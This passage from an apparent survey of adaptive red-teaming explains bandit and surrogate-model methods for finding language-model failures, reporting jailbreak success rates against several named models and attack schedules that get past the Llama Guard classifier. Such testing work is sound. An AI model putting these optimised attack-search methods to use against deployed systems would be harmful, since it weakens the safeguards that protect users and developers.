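The guarantee also requires the slope to change gradually. Before sampling error, the estimate is too low by at most 7M/m, where M is the largest second derivative, and the proof requires m to be at least 8M/L. A cone-shaped peak fails this condition because its slope reverses abruptly at the tip. Even the gentlest smooth bump with a height of 0.8 and a radius of 0.04 has M of about 2,000 and L of about 40, so the proof requires 400 bins per side. Bubeck and colleagues propose a schedule for choosing m from T, but in one dimension, with their slower-converging setting, it reaches 400 bins only when T is over four trillion.

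A coarser grid underestimates the slope. Suppose the line is divided into 10 bins, each bin receives 100 queries, and the cone-shaped region from the example lies inside one bin. About 32% of the queries in that bin fail, so the estimated slope is 3.2 instead of 20. The margin adds 4.9, which brings the estimate to about 8. If no failure region existed, the margin alone would still give an estimate of 4.9.

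The method also needs at least three bins per side, or 59,049 bins in ten dimensions. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* adapts the estimator to several players searching at once, as a team of testers might. That 2026 paper still uses a uniform grid, so the number of bins remains a problem.

### Running several guesses in parallel

Another approach is to run several searches with different guesses at the smoothness and see which does best. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2015) does this with HOO, the tree-based search. HOO's settings ν and ρ set the assumed limit on how much the failure probability can vary within a region at each depth. On a difficult test function, HOO got stuck at a local peak when ρ was too low and wasted queries on exploration when ρ was too high.

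Parallel optimistic optimisation (POO) runs copies of HOO with different values of ρ and gives each copy the same number of evaluations. It then picks the copy with the highest average reward and returns a random point from those that copy tried. A modest number of copies is enough because HOO's guarantee weakens only gradually as ρ rises above its ideal value. With regions that split in two and a maximum ρ of 0.9, POO's formula for the number of copies gives 23 for 10,000 evaluations, which POO rounds up to 32.

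If every copy ran its own queries, each would get only about 300. Grill and colleagues therefore let the copies share results. In their experiment with 100 copies, only two on average needed a new evaluation at each step, and the other 98 reused earlier results. POO almost matched the best single setting of HOO that they tried.

POO's proven error bound is at most about √(ln n) times that of HOO with ideal settings, or about 3 times for 10,000 evaluations. But this factor leaves out a constant that depends on ν, which POO fixes at a maximum value. With two-way splits and a maximum ρ of 0.9, setting the maximum ν 20 times too high multiplies that constant by about 360 million. While every response is safe, its copies of HOO have identical averages, so POO can't tell which guess is right and doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to find the first failure.

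Hadiji describes a simpler version that retests its candidates before choosing one. For T = 10,000, it runs 14 grid searches, with 2, 4, 8 bins and so on, using 357 queries each. Each search produces one candidate prompt. The method then sends each candidate 357 more times and keeps the one with the highest new average. The new averages have standard errors below three percentage points, so a prompt that scored well by luck in the first half is unlikely to be chosen.

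### Why low regret and adaptation conflict

Parallel guesses work for finding one good prompt, but not for minimizing total regret. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, proved that no strategy can achieve the best regret rate at every level of smoothness without extra information. The level of smoothness here is the exponent α in a condition of the form p(x*) − p(x) ≤ dist(x, x*)^α, where a smaller α allows a steeper drop near the peak.

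*On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* (Locatelli, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example that also assumes the share of arms within Δ of the best is at most proportional to Δ. The best possible regret is then of order √T when α = 1 and T^(2/3) when α = 1/2. Any strategy that achieves √T when α = 1 must have regret of at least order T^(3/4) on some function with α = 1/2. For T = 10,000, ignoring constants, these rates are 100, 464 and 1,000.

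The proof compares two situations that a strategy can't tell apart without incurring too much regret. In both, most prompts fail 50% of the time and those in a broad peak fail 55% of the time. The second situation also has a narrow peak of 60% in one of 50 small cells. Let T be 100,000, and suppose the strategy's regret is at most 100 when there is no narrow peak.

In that situation, each query to one of the cells adds 0.05 to the regret, so the strategy can send at most 2,000 queries there, and at least one cell gets no more than 40. If the narrow peak were in that cell, 40 queries at its exact centre would produce about 24 failures instead of 20, with a standard error of about 3. The strategy would probably miss the peak, keep querying the broad one, and accumulate a regret of about 5,000.

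A more careful strategy could send 400 queries to each cell and almost always find the narrow peak. Its regret would be about 2,000 when the peak exists, but at least 1,000 when it doesn't. The right choice depends on whether such steep peaks are possible, which is unknown here.

Hadiji calculates how much extra regret an algorithm must incur when it doesn't know the smoothness constant, and gives an algorithm, MeDZO, that incurs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors. MeDZO starts with a fine grid and zooms out to coarser ones. With T = 10,000 and its parameter B set to √T, it spends 256 queries on 256 bins, then 512 queries on 128 bins, and so on. Each later stage also has extra arms that replay a random choice from an earlier stage, so the algorithm can still exploit a narrow peak after the bins become too coarse to isolate it.

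The table shows the resulting regret rates for T = 10,000 on a line, without the extra condition in Locatelli's example. The last column gives the limit for very flat peaks.

| Search | L = 1 | L = 20 | Very flat peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness known | 464 | 1,260 | 100 |
| MeDZO with B = T^(2/3) | 464 | 2,080 | 464 |
| MeDZO with B = √T | 1,000 | 4,470 | 100 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which in the proof are large enough to make the bounds meaningless at this budget. The figures show only how the rates compare. When the peak has an ordinary Lipschitz slope and only L is unknown, the regret can grow as L^(1/2) instead of L^(1/3), a fairly small increase. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this increase because their condition on second derivatives rules out some of the narrow peaks used in the proof.

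The impossibility result matters little to a tester who wants the worst prompt, because only the final recommendation counts. The careful strategy above can spend 20,000 queries on the cells and still find the right peak. Hadiji shows that not knowing the smoothness adds only logarithmic factors to the best possible rate for this goal. The impossibility result does matter if the tester wants as many failures as possible, counting repeats.

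Knowing the highest failure probability also removes the conflict. In the example, a tester who knew that some prompt fails 60% of the time would keep looking after finding one that fails 55% of the time. Locatelli's strategy runs several searches with different smoothness settings and always gives the next √T queries to the search with the smallest total shortfall from the known maximum. In red-teaming, the maximum might be known when the target uses greedy decoding, because it is 1 if outputs are truly repeatable and at least one prompt fails.

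### Isolated violations and judge errors

So far, the failure probability has been Lipschitz for some L, even if the tester doesn't know its value. But the failure probability may be smooth except at a few prompts, such as those containing a planted trigger. Raising L to fit these prompts would make distances useless for the rest of the pool.

Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, study a model that could describe this, in which an adversary changes the rewards of a Lipschitz bandit by at most C in total over the search. A weak adversary decides on each change before seeing which arm the algorithm picks, and a strong one decides afterwards. Kang and colleagues give algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T against both, even when C is unknown.

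Suppose a smooth function predicts that a prompt fails 10% of the time, but it actually fails 90% of the time. Each query to that prompt counts as a corruption of about 0.8, so 50 queries add 40 to the total corruption C. A judge that mislabels 1% of responses also adds about 100 to C over 10,000 queries. If the judge errs mainly on certain topics, it resembles the strong adversary, because its errors depend on the prompt. At a constant error rate, C grows in proportion to the number of queries T, so the total damage can too.

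The model describes judge errors better than it describes isolated failures. A robust algorithm is designed not to be misled by a surprising reward, but in red-teaming that reward may be the failure the tester is looking for. A better approach is to retest surprising results and report those that recur, without letting them change L for the whole pool.

### Letting the guess grow

Some recent optimisation methods start with a low guess for L and raise it during the search. *Every Call is Precious* introduced one, ECP, which did better than 10 other methods across 30 test problems. ECP assumes noise-free evaluations. *ECPv2* (Fourati, Alouini and Aggarwal, 2026) describes ECP's rule for skipping candidates that can't match the best value so far. The rule is the same as LIPO's, with the current guess, ε, in place of L.

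For example, suppose the best severity score so far is 0.8 and ε is 2. ECP skips any candidate within 0.4 of a prompt that scored 0, because such a candidate could not reach 0.8 if L were 2. ECP multiplies ε by a fixed factor after each evaluation and whenever it has rejected too many candidates in a row, so regions it excluded too early can become available again.

This saves the queries that Malherbe and Vayatis's adaptive version of LIPO uses for uniform random sampling to estimate L. But like LIPO, ECP is the same as random search until a response scores above 0. After that, noise can inflate the best value. If each response scores 0 or 1, a single failure sets the best value to 1, even if the prompt fails only 5% of the time. To correct for this, the tester would have to average many responses per prompt, which would use up the queries that ECP was meant to save.

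### A search that does not rely on one guess

None of these methods finds a safe value of L for a flat pool with a few narrow peaks, but a tester can limit the damage from a wrong guess. The following procedure is a suggestion for a budget of 10,000 queries.

1. Send random prompts until one fails. Before the first failure, knowing L would help very little, and random search works whatever L is.

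2. Choose several values of L, spaced by a constant factor. The lowest can be the typical slope from the pilot. The highest should be about 1 divided by the typical distance between nearest neighbours, because at higher values most prompts count as unrelated. If nearest neighbours are about 0.05 apart, the values might be 1, 4 and 16. Run one search for each value and let them share results, as in POO.

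3. Keep sending 20% of the remaining queries to prompts drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of earlier results. These queries can reach regions that every value of L has wrongly marked as covered. If one random query in 1,000 produces a failure, 2,000 of them have an 86% chance of finding at least one.

4. Check the neighbours of each confirmed failure. Suppose a prompt fails in 80 of 100 responses. With L = 4, every prompt within 0.05 of it should fail at least 60% of the time, or 52% if the first prompt's true rate is only 72%. Send ten such neighbours 20 times each. A neighbour that fails 52% of the time has less than a 1% chance of producing four or fewer failures, so a result that low is strong evidence against L = 4. It is also evidence against L = 1, which predicts an even higher rate.

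5. Retest that neighbour before acting on the result. If it still fails too rarely, stop the searches with L = 1 and L = 4 and divide their queries between the search with L = 16 and the random reserve. At a distance of 0.05, L = 16 predicts almost nothing about the neighbours of this prompt, so it will pass the check whatever they do. If only that search survives, distances are providing little help and most of the budget should go to random queries or a different method.

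6. Before naming a worst prompt, take the best candidate from each search and from the random reserve, and send all of them the same number of new queries.

The neighbour check can rule out a value of L but can't confirm one. If all ten neighbours fail as predicted, L = 4 is plausible around that failure, but another region could be much steeper. The random queries should therefore continue until the budget runs out, even if every check has passed.

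## Running an adaptive search over embedded prompts

The algorithms described so far choose points in a space of embeddings. To run one on a language model, a tester has to turn those points into prompts, get answers in a reasonable time, and use each label to learn about untested prompts. The published systems that do this use a surrogate model instead of the zooming algorithm. A surrogate model is fitted to past results, takes little compute to run, and predicts which untested prompts will cause failures.

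### The loop

The systems differ in their details, but a typical search goes like this:

1. Build a pool of candidate prompts, or set up a language model to write them.
2. Compute an embedding for each candidate.
3. If the embeddings are long, reduce them to fewer dimensions.
4. Send a small random sample to the target, have the judge label the responses, and fit the surrogate to the results.
5. Score the candidates by the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty, and choose the next batch.
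6. Send the batch, judge the responses and refit the surrogate.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 1,000 queries and batches of 20, the tester chooses about 50 batches. Embedding and scoring the candidates uses none of the query budget, so the program can compare thousands of prompts before it sends one.

Step 3 shortens the embeddings that the surrogate learns from. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* reduces embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 with UMAP, a method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. In a test on Mistral-7B, the search learned faster with 10 dimensions than with 50.

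The reduction also changes the distances, so a slope measured on the original embeddings no longer applies and the tester has to repeat the pilot study on the reduced ones. Two prompts that differ only in a discarded direction get the same reduced embedding, so the surrogate makes the same prediction for both. Ten dimensions are still far too many for a Lipschitz guarantee to help, since the hidden failure region described earlier could be in any of 9.8 million places.

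### From a point to a prompt

A Lipschitz bandit on a continuous space assumes that the tester can play any point the algorithm picks. But an encoder only maps text to points, not points back to text, and most points are not the embedding of any sensible prompt.

The simplest solution is to choose only from a pool of prompts, where every point already has a text. This limits how far a search can zoom. If 10,000 prompts fill a ten-dimensional cube evenly, cutting every side in half gives 1,024 smaller cubes with about ten prompts in each. Cutting every side in half again gives over a million cubes, at least 99% of them empty. The search also can't find more failing prompts than the pool contains.

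*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extends the pool by replacing up to three words in a promising prompt. A language model generates up to 40 replacements for each word, and the program keeps those with the same part of speech. A 20-word prompt could have about 73 million three-word replacements, so the program replaces one word at a time and keeps the best version at each step, scoring at most 2,400 versions in total. It computes each version's embedding before sending anything to the target, so the surrogate's prediction applies to the exact text that the target will receive.

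A language model can also write new prompts from examples or instructions. This lets the search cover the widest range of prompts but gives the tester the least control, because a new prompt may be far from the region the tester was aiming for. *ProEval* deals with this by recording each result at the embedding of the finished prompt. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* records it at the embedding of the instruction given to the writing model, so each arm is an instruction, and its failure probability is an average over all the prompts the writing model might produce from it.

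### Four ways to predict untested prompts

For an untested prompt, the zooming algorithm gives only an upper bound on the chance of failure. It therefore can't rank 10,000 untested prompts by how likely they are to fail, which a tester with 1,000 queries needs to do.

A Gaussian process makes predictions by treating the failure probabilities of different prompts as correlated, with a higher correlation for prompts that are closer together. Suppose it starts with the same average prediction m for every prompt, and one query to prompt x₁ returns y₁, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The new prediction for another prompt x is

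m + [k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)] × (y₁ − m)

Here k is the covariance between two prompts and σ² is the variance of the noise in one response. For example, suppose the prior mean m is 0.05, the prior standard deviation is 0.2, and σ² is 0.05. If x has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, a failure at x₁ raises the prediction for x from 5% to 39%, while a safe response lowers it only to 3.2%. If the correlation is 0.1, a failure raises the prediction to 9%. A failure changes the prediction much more than a safe response does, but both reduce the uncertainty about x by the same amount.

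The program usually estimates from the data how fast the correlation falls with distance. This rate resembles the Lipschitz constant, but it describes typical differences instead of the largest one, so one pair of nearby prompts with very different scores doesn't make the distances useless. The program can't estimate the rate if every score in the log is zero.

Gaussian processes have two other drawbacks. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fit theirs to at most 1,000 results, chosen to be far apart. The standard version also assumes that results vary around the prediction in a bell curve, which is wrong for labels of 0 and 1. *ProEval* uses it anyway, because the version designed for such labels needs approximations and often did worse when *ProEval* tested both on estimating a model's average failure rate.

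A neural bandit replaces the correlations with a small neural network that takes an embedding and predicts the reward. It also needs a measure of uncertainty. The one in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* is

variance = λ × (g₁²/u₁ + g₂²/u₂ + …)

with one term for each weight in the network. The number gᵢ is how much the prediction would change per unit of change in weight i. The number uᵢ starts at λ and grows by gᵢ² with every trial, so the variance is small for prompts that depend on the same weights as those already tested. The program then draws a random value around each prediction, with this variance, and plays the arm with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling.

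The setting λ controls how long the search keeps exploring. In a network with one weight and g = 1, the variance after n trials is λ/(λ + n). After ten trials, the standard deviation is 0.30 if λ is 1 and 0.03 if λ is 0.01, so with the smaller value the search soon follows its predictions almost exactly.

Nearest neighbours is the simplest surrogate. It needs no training and did nearly as well as boosted decision trees on AIRBench. But it has no built-in uncertainty estimate, so two failures among 20 neighbours give the same prediction whether the neighbours are close or far away.

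| Surrogate | Prediction for an untested prompt | Prompts it chooses while every label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming | Only an upper bound | A few prompts, many times each |
| Gaussian process | Past results, weighted by similarity | Those least like the prompts already tested |
| Neural bandit | Output of a small network | Largely random, with a preference for unfamiliar ones |
| Nearest neighbours | Average of the closest results | All prompts tie |

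The three systems below show that adaptive search can beat random search. None of their surrogates was compared with nearest neighbours or zooming, so it is unclear whether a Gaussian process or a neural network is needed.

### Sending queries in parallel

If each query takes an hour, as a long agent task might, 1,000 queries take six weeks one at a time and 20 hours in batches of 50. But with batches, the search has to choose all 50 prompts before any of their results are available. A plain UCB rule would fill the batch with copies of one prompt, because the scores don't change until new results arrive.

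This matters less for zooming than it might seem. In the example worked by hand, the algorithm sent about 200 queries in a row to one prompt, so sending them in four batches of 50 would have changed nothing.

Feng, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback*, designed an algorithm specifically for batches. It divides the space into cubes with sides of length r and sends the same number of queries to each:

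n = 16 ln T / r²

When the results are in, it drops every cube whose average reward is more than 4r below the best cube's average, then cuts the remaining cubes into smaller ones for the next batch. The threshold is 4r because sampling noise can shift a cube's measured average by up to r, and the reward at any point in the cube can differ from the cube's true average by up to another r. The measured average is therefore within 2r of the reward at every point in the cube, and comparing two cubes doubles this to 4r.

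The algorithm needs surprisingly few batches. With a suitable sequence of cube sizes, on the order of ln ln T batches are enough to match the regret rate of one-at-a-time search, up to logarithmic factors, and any algorithm that matches it needs at least that order of batches. This sequence depends on the zooming dimension, which a tester doesn't know. Halving r each time avoids the problem but takes on the order of ln T batches.

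The number of queries is a much bigger obstacle. With T = 10,000 and halving cubes, the first batch sends 147 queries to a single cube. In ten dimensions, the second batch has 1,024 cubes and needs about 600,000 queries. Even in two dimensions, the algorithm can't drop a cube until r is below 1/4, because dropping one takes a gap of more than 4r and failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Halving first brings r below 1/4 at r = 1/8, where the batch has 64 cubes and also needs about 600,000 queries. The formula allows for noisier rewards than labels of 0 and 1. Those labels would need only a quarter as many queries, but 150,000 is still far over the budget.

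Feng and colleagues also show a run on a square that used 80,000 plays and four rounds of results. Following the formula would have taken more than 80,000 plays in the first two rounds, so the run must have used fewer plays per cube than the theory requires. A tester could do the same but would lose the guarantee.

Surrogates make batching more efficient. Lee and colleagues build a batch of ten from the 200 highest-scoring prompts, each time adding the prompt that gives the batch's covariance matrix the largest determinant. For two prompts with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ², which is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, so the rule avoids near-duplicates. Thompson sampling can also produce varied batches, because each prompt in the batch can come from a separate random draw.

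### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues called their method Bayesian red teaming, after Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probability model such as a Gaussian process to look for the maximum of a function that is impractical to evaluate many times. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot. The judge, a classifier, scored each exchange for offensiveness from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a failure. The chatbot used greedy decoding, so the search sent each prompt only once.

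The search began with 50 random prompts and then chose batches of ten by expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new score would exceed a reference value, counting shortfalls as zero. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the reference is the best score so far, so only a higher score counts as an improvement. Lee and colleagues capped each test score at 0 when setting the reference, so a new failure remained valuable even if it scored no higher than earlier ones. They also subtracted a penalty for wording that resembled earlier failures, and raised the penalty whenever the failures became too alike.

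Editing required two Gaussian processes. One predicted the highest score that the program could reach by editing a given prompt, and the other predicted the score of each edited version.

The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced failures. The "Most offensive first" column shows a baseline that applies the classifier to the prompts alone and sends the 20,000 highest-scoring ones, without learning from responses.

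| Pool | Prompts in pool | Random | Pool search | Most offensive first | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 39.1 |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 41.3 |
| Questions written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 70.8 |

The percentages understate how well some of the pool searches did. If the ConvAI2 pool fails at the rate found by random sampling, it contains about 1,300 failing prompts, so no search of that pool could have scored much above 6%. The pool search found about 860, or two thirds, of these by testing 17% of the prompts. Editing exceeded this limit because it could create failing prompts that weren't in the pool.

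The simple baseline beat the pool search on two of these four pools and came close on the others. Offensive prompts tend to get offensive replies, so a tester who knows this can find many failures without a surrogate. With each prompt's offensiveness score added to its embedding, the pool search matched or beat the baseline on all four pools. On the OPT-66B questions, the search's failure rate rose from 11.4% to 52.5%.

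To find less obvious failures, Lee and colleagues removed all offensive prompts from two of the pools and required edited prompts to be inoffensive too. Random search then found failures in 0.6% of queries on the Bloom pool and 0.8% on ConvAI2. Editing, with the offensiveness score included, found them in 15.6% and 21.2%, respectively. These are less than half the same method's rates without the restriction, so much of its success had come from offensive prompts.

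A search that tries to raise a classifier's score may find false positives as well as real failures. Lee and colleagues asked three people to rate each of 500 edited ConvAI2 prompts with the chatbot's replies. The classifier had flagged 224, and a majority of the raters confirmed 131 of those (58.5%). Counting only confirmed failures reduces editing's success rate on ConvAI2 to about 26%. The researchers didn't check the failures from random search, but even if all of those were real, editing would have been more than 20 times as productive.

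### ProEval

*ProEval*, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in April 2026, uses a Gaussian process that learns its starting assumptions from earlier results on other models. It looks for all the prompts whose failure score is above a threshold instead of the single worst one. A prompt qualifies for testing if

prediction + β × standard deviation ≥ threshold

and the program sends the qualifying prompt with the largest variance. The left side is a UCB-style score, but the program uses it only to decide which prompts qualify.

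Suppose the threshold is 0.5, β is 1, and three prompts have these predictions:

| Prompt | Prediction | Standard deviation | Score | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |

An ordinary UCB rule would send A, which has the highest score. ProEval sends B, because A's result is already fairly predictable and B's would reveal more. It ignores C despite its greater uncertainty, because even an optimistic estimate for C is below the threshold.

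The main experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash for wrong answers, with 100 queries per run. The questions came from two sets: StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. ProEval also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions in the style of each set, giving it example questions, called anchors, that the Gaussian process had marked as likely failures.

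Another version ran UCB1 with each topic as an arm. The reward was the share of questions on that topic that the target got wrong. The chosen anchors could come from any topic, and Gemini 3 Pro had to apply their pattern of reasoning to the topic UCB1 picked.

| Search | Failures, StrategyQA | Failures, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Pool search with the threshold rule | 48.0% | 30.0% |
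| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions from random anchors | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions from chosen anchors | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New questions from chosen anchors, topics by UCB1 | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The pool search was about three times as productive as random choice on StrategyQA and four times as productive on GSM8K. It reached its first failure after 3 or 4 queries, compared with 9 to 12 for random choice. Its failures were slightly less varied, scoring about 0.55 on a diversity scale from 0 to 1, versus 0.59 for random choice. Choosing the anchors well also mattered, because random anchors gave no improvement over unguided writing.

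The topic search had the highest failure rate in the table on GSM8K, but did worse than unguided writing on StrategyQA. UCB1 probably contributed little, because 100 queries are too few for it to learn which topics are best. With ten topics and ten queries each, the standard confidence radius would be 0.96, so the algorithm would keep rotating through all the topics even if some had much higher failure rates. ProEval's run did spread its queries almost perfectly evenly across topics. The poor StrategyQA result may be specific to Gemini 3 Pro as the writer. When five other models wrote the questions, the topic search found failures in 26% to 42% of StrategyQA queries, compared with 7% to 15% for unguided writing.

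The answer keys for new questions can be wrong. The researchers solved 80 of the generated questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro's key was right for 90%. On five of the eight questions with wrong keys, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, which the test counted as correct. Wrong keys therefore seem to have hidden more failures than they falsely added.

ProEval also estimates a model's average failure rate, and for this task it compares two ways to measure similarity between prompts. One uses embeddings, and the other uses scores from other models, much like Saban's behavioural embeddings. The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, after testing 1% of each benchmark.

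| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Unmodified embeddings | 12.8 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Embeddings tuned on past results | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| Other models' scores | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

For this target, the other models' scores gave a smaller error than either kind of embedding on all nine benchmarks. Unmodified embeddings did worse than a random sample on seven of them, but the pool search that found failures in 48% of StrategyQA queries used the same kind of embedding. A surrogate only has to rank some prompts above others to find failures, but it needs accurate predicted values to estimate an average.

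Other models' scores are less useful when the target fails in unusual ways. On GSM8K, using them gave an error of 29.8 points for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 1.4 for unmodified embeddings. The researchers didn't use these scores in the search for failures, so we don't know whether they would improve it.

### Adaptive Instruction Composition

The second system from April 2026, described in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, builds instructions from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them, all from an existing public collection. In the main experiments, each instruction combines one request with one tactic, which gives about 670 million possible instructions. An attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, turns the chosen instruction into a prompt, and a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-2, judges the target's response.

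The neural bandit receives ten numbers for the request and ten for the tactic. Its network has 2,201 weights and takes one training step after each trial. The baseline, WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random. The researchers ran both systems for 10,000 trials against each of three targets and tried two levels of exploration. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

| | Random | More exploration (λ = 1) | Less exploration (λ = 0.01) |
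|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 (8.8%) | 1,552 (15.5%) | 4,500 (45.0%) |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

With less exploration, the search had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more requests. It used each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics. With more exploration, it had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random combination, and its attacks were no more alike. The first setting might suit a tester who wants many examples for safety training, but the second is better for learning which requests the model mishandles.

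The results for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B followed the same pattern. Against Mistral-7B, the average similarity of successful attacks rose from 0.26 among the first 500 to 0.42 among the last when the search explored less, but stayed near 0.27 when it explored more.

The earlier finding that the bandit learns faster with embeddings trained to group similar sentences comes from comparing SBERT, a family of such encoders, with BERT, a general language model. Against Mistral-7B, with λ at 0.01, SBERT embeddings also gave a higher success rate than either of two kinds of BERT embedding. This suggests that the search benefits when similar texts are close together, since a success then raises the predictions for related instructions. However, the system's SBERT encoder is built on MPNet, a newer model than BERT, which may account for some of the difference.

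Other choices mattered less. Replacing Thompson sampling with a UCB rule lowered the final success rate against Mistral-7B from 78% to about 75%. Scoring 1,000 or 1,500 candidates per trial instead of 500 made no measurable difference, and neither did adding a second hidden layer. The bandit also added little running time. A run against Llama-3-70B took 100 to 120 GPU hours, nearly all of it spent on the three language models, and random combination took about as long.

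### How common the failures were

Neither of the 2026 systems targeted rare failures. In their main experiments, the random baselines found failures on about 5% to 30% of queries. The lowest rate in any of ProEval's comparisons was 2.6%, for unguided maths questions written by a weaker model. At 5%, random search finds its first failure after about 20 queries, so the surrogate has an example to learn from almost immediately.

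If the failure rate were one in 10,000, a hundred random queries, the budget of a ProEval run, would have a 1% chance of including a failure. The 10,000 trials of Adaptive Instruction Composition would include one failure on average if the system chose at random, and the neural bandit would train only on zeros until the first failure occurred. The experiments therefore don't show that either system can find rare failures.

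Lee and colleagues came closest, with failure rates of 0.6% to 1.1% under random sampling on their hardest pools, but their judge gave graded scores. At a rate of 0.8%, the 50 random starting prompts would contain no failures about two thirds of the time, yet the Gaussian process would still have 50 different scores to learn from. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the search with labels of 0 and 1, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the graded scores.

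A tester without graded scores could instead train the bandit on a model that fails more often. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* trained its bandit against Mistral-7B, then used it on Llama-3-70B for 5,000 trials without further training. The success rate was 18.4% with more exploration and 25.4% with less, compared with 8.8% for random combination. The higher rate is a lift of 2.9, a little above the 2.5 for Qwen on AIRBench. However, rare failures may not resemble a weaker model's failures, and the experiment did not test this.

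## Other ways to spend the same budget

Surrogate searches help little if failing prompts are scattered, and they need a few failures before they can learn anything. Other methods ignore the distance between prompts. Each relies on a different assumption, and some measure how often failures happen instead of looking for new ones.

### Bandits over a short list of arms

With ten arms instead of ten thousand, an ordinary bandit can try every arm many times and doesn't need information about which arms are alike. *Red-Bandit* has ten arms, one for each attack style. It trains a separate version of a small language model to write prompts in each style, and a bandit picks the style for each attempt.

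An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B separated the effect of the bandit from the effect of training the prompt writers. Each version of the system got one attempt at each of 104 harmful requests, and the bandit could learn from one request to the next. With neither the bandit nor the training, 40 attempts succeeded. The bandit alone raised this to 53, the training alone to 58, and both together to 61. The bandit added only three successes when the prompt writers were already trained, a difference that could easily be chance.

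Against GPT-4o, the UCB version of the system succeeded on 30% of requests at the first attempt and 93% within ten. The 93% isn't evidence that the bandit learned anything, because ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed 97% of the time. These tests also counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

The bandit's choices also don't reliably show where a model is weakest. Against GPT-4o, the UCB version chose slang in 7% of attempts. Another version, which picked the best style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, chose slang in 46%.

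A bandit over styles is useful if some styles cause failures much more often than others and the best one causes them often enough to stand out. Suppose the best of ten styles causes a failure once in 200 queries on average. If a 1,000-query budget is split equally, that style gets 100 queries, and there is a 61% chance that none of them produces a failure. ProEval's topic search similarly had too few queries for UCB1 to learn which topics were best.

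### How much comes from knowing the answer already

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) separates three kinds of information a tester can use to choose attacks. Its schedulers chose from a fixed library of 30 attack methods and could make five attempts at each harmful request. The simplest scheduler ranked the methods by their success rates on 50 earlier requests. Others added a language model's judgement of which methods suited the request, feedback from the requests already tested, or both. The scheduler that added only feedback used Thompson sampling.

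The table shows the percentage of requests on which an attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded within five attempts. Llama Guard is a classifier that screens for unsafe content.

| Added to the ranking | No defence, past success rates known | No defence, past rates unknown | Llama Guard, past rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Language model's judgement | 79.0 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Feedback | 77.6 | 64.0 | 25.4 |
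| Both | 79.8 | 61.0 | 34.6 |

Without a defence, using past success rates raised success from 19% with a random order to 77%, and the other two sources together added less than three points. Feedback was most useful when past rates were missing or out of date. With Llama Guard in place, the method that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and a scheduler that relied on the old ranking succeeded on only 19% of requests.

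Exploration can also lower the success rate when the old ranking is already good. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed ranking succeeded at the first attempt on 92% of requests, compared with 86% for Thompson sampling.

Feedback was also more token-efficient than the language model's judgement. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, Thompson sampling reduced the tokens spent on attacks from about 3,500 to 2,400 per request. Adding the language model's judgement to the feedback did not reduce attack tokens further, and its rankings used almost 12,000 tokens per request, although about 90% of its input came from a cache.

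### Choosing which agent tasks to repeat

When each test is a long agent task, each task can be an arm. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, recorded 824 runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (the agent only had to look something up) to 5 (it had to do something irreversible). The reward for finding a failed run was its scenario's impact score. They replayed the recorded runs to compare search methods on identical data.

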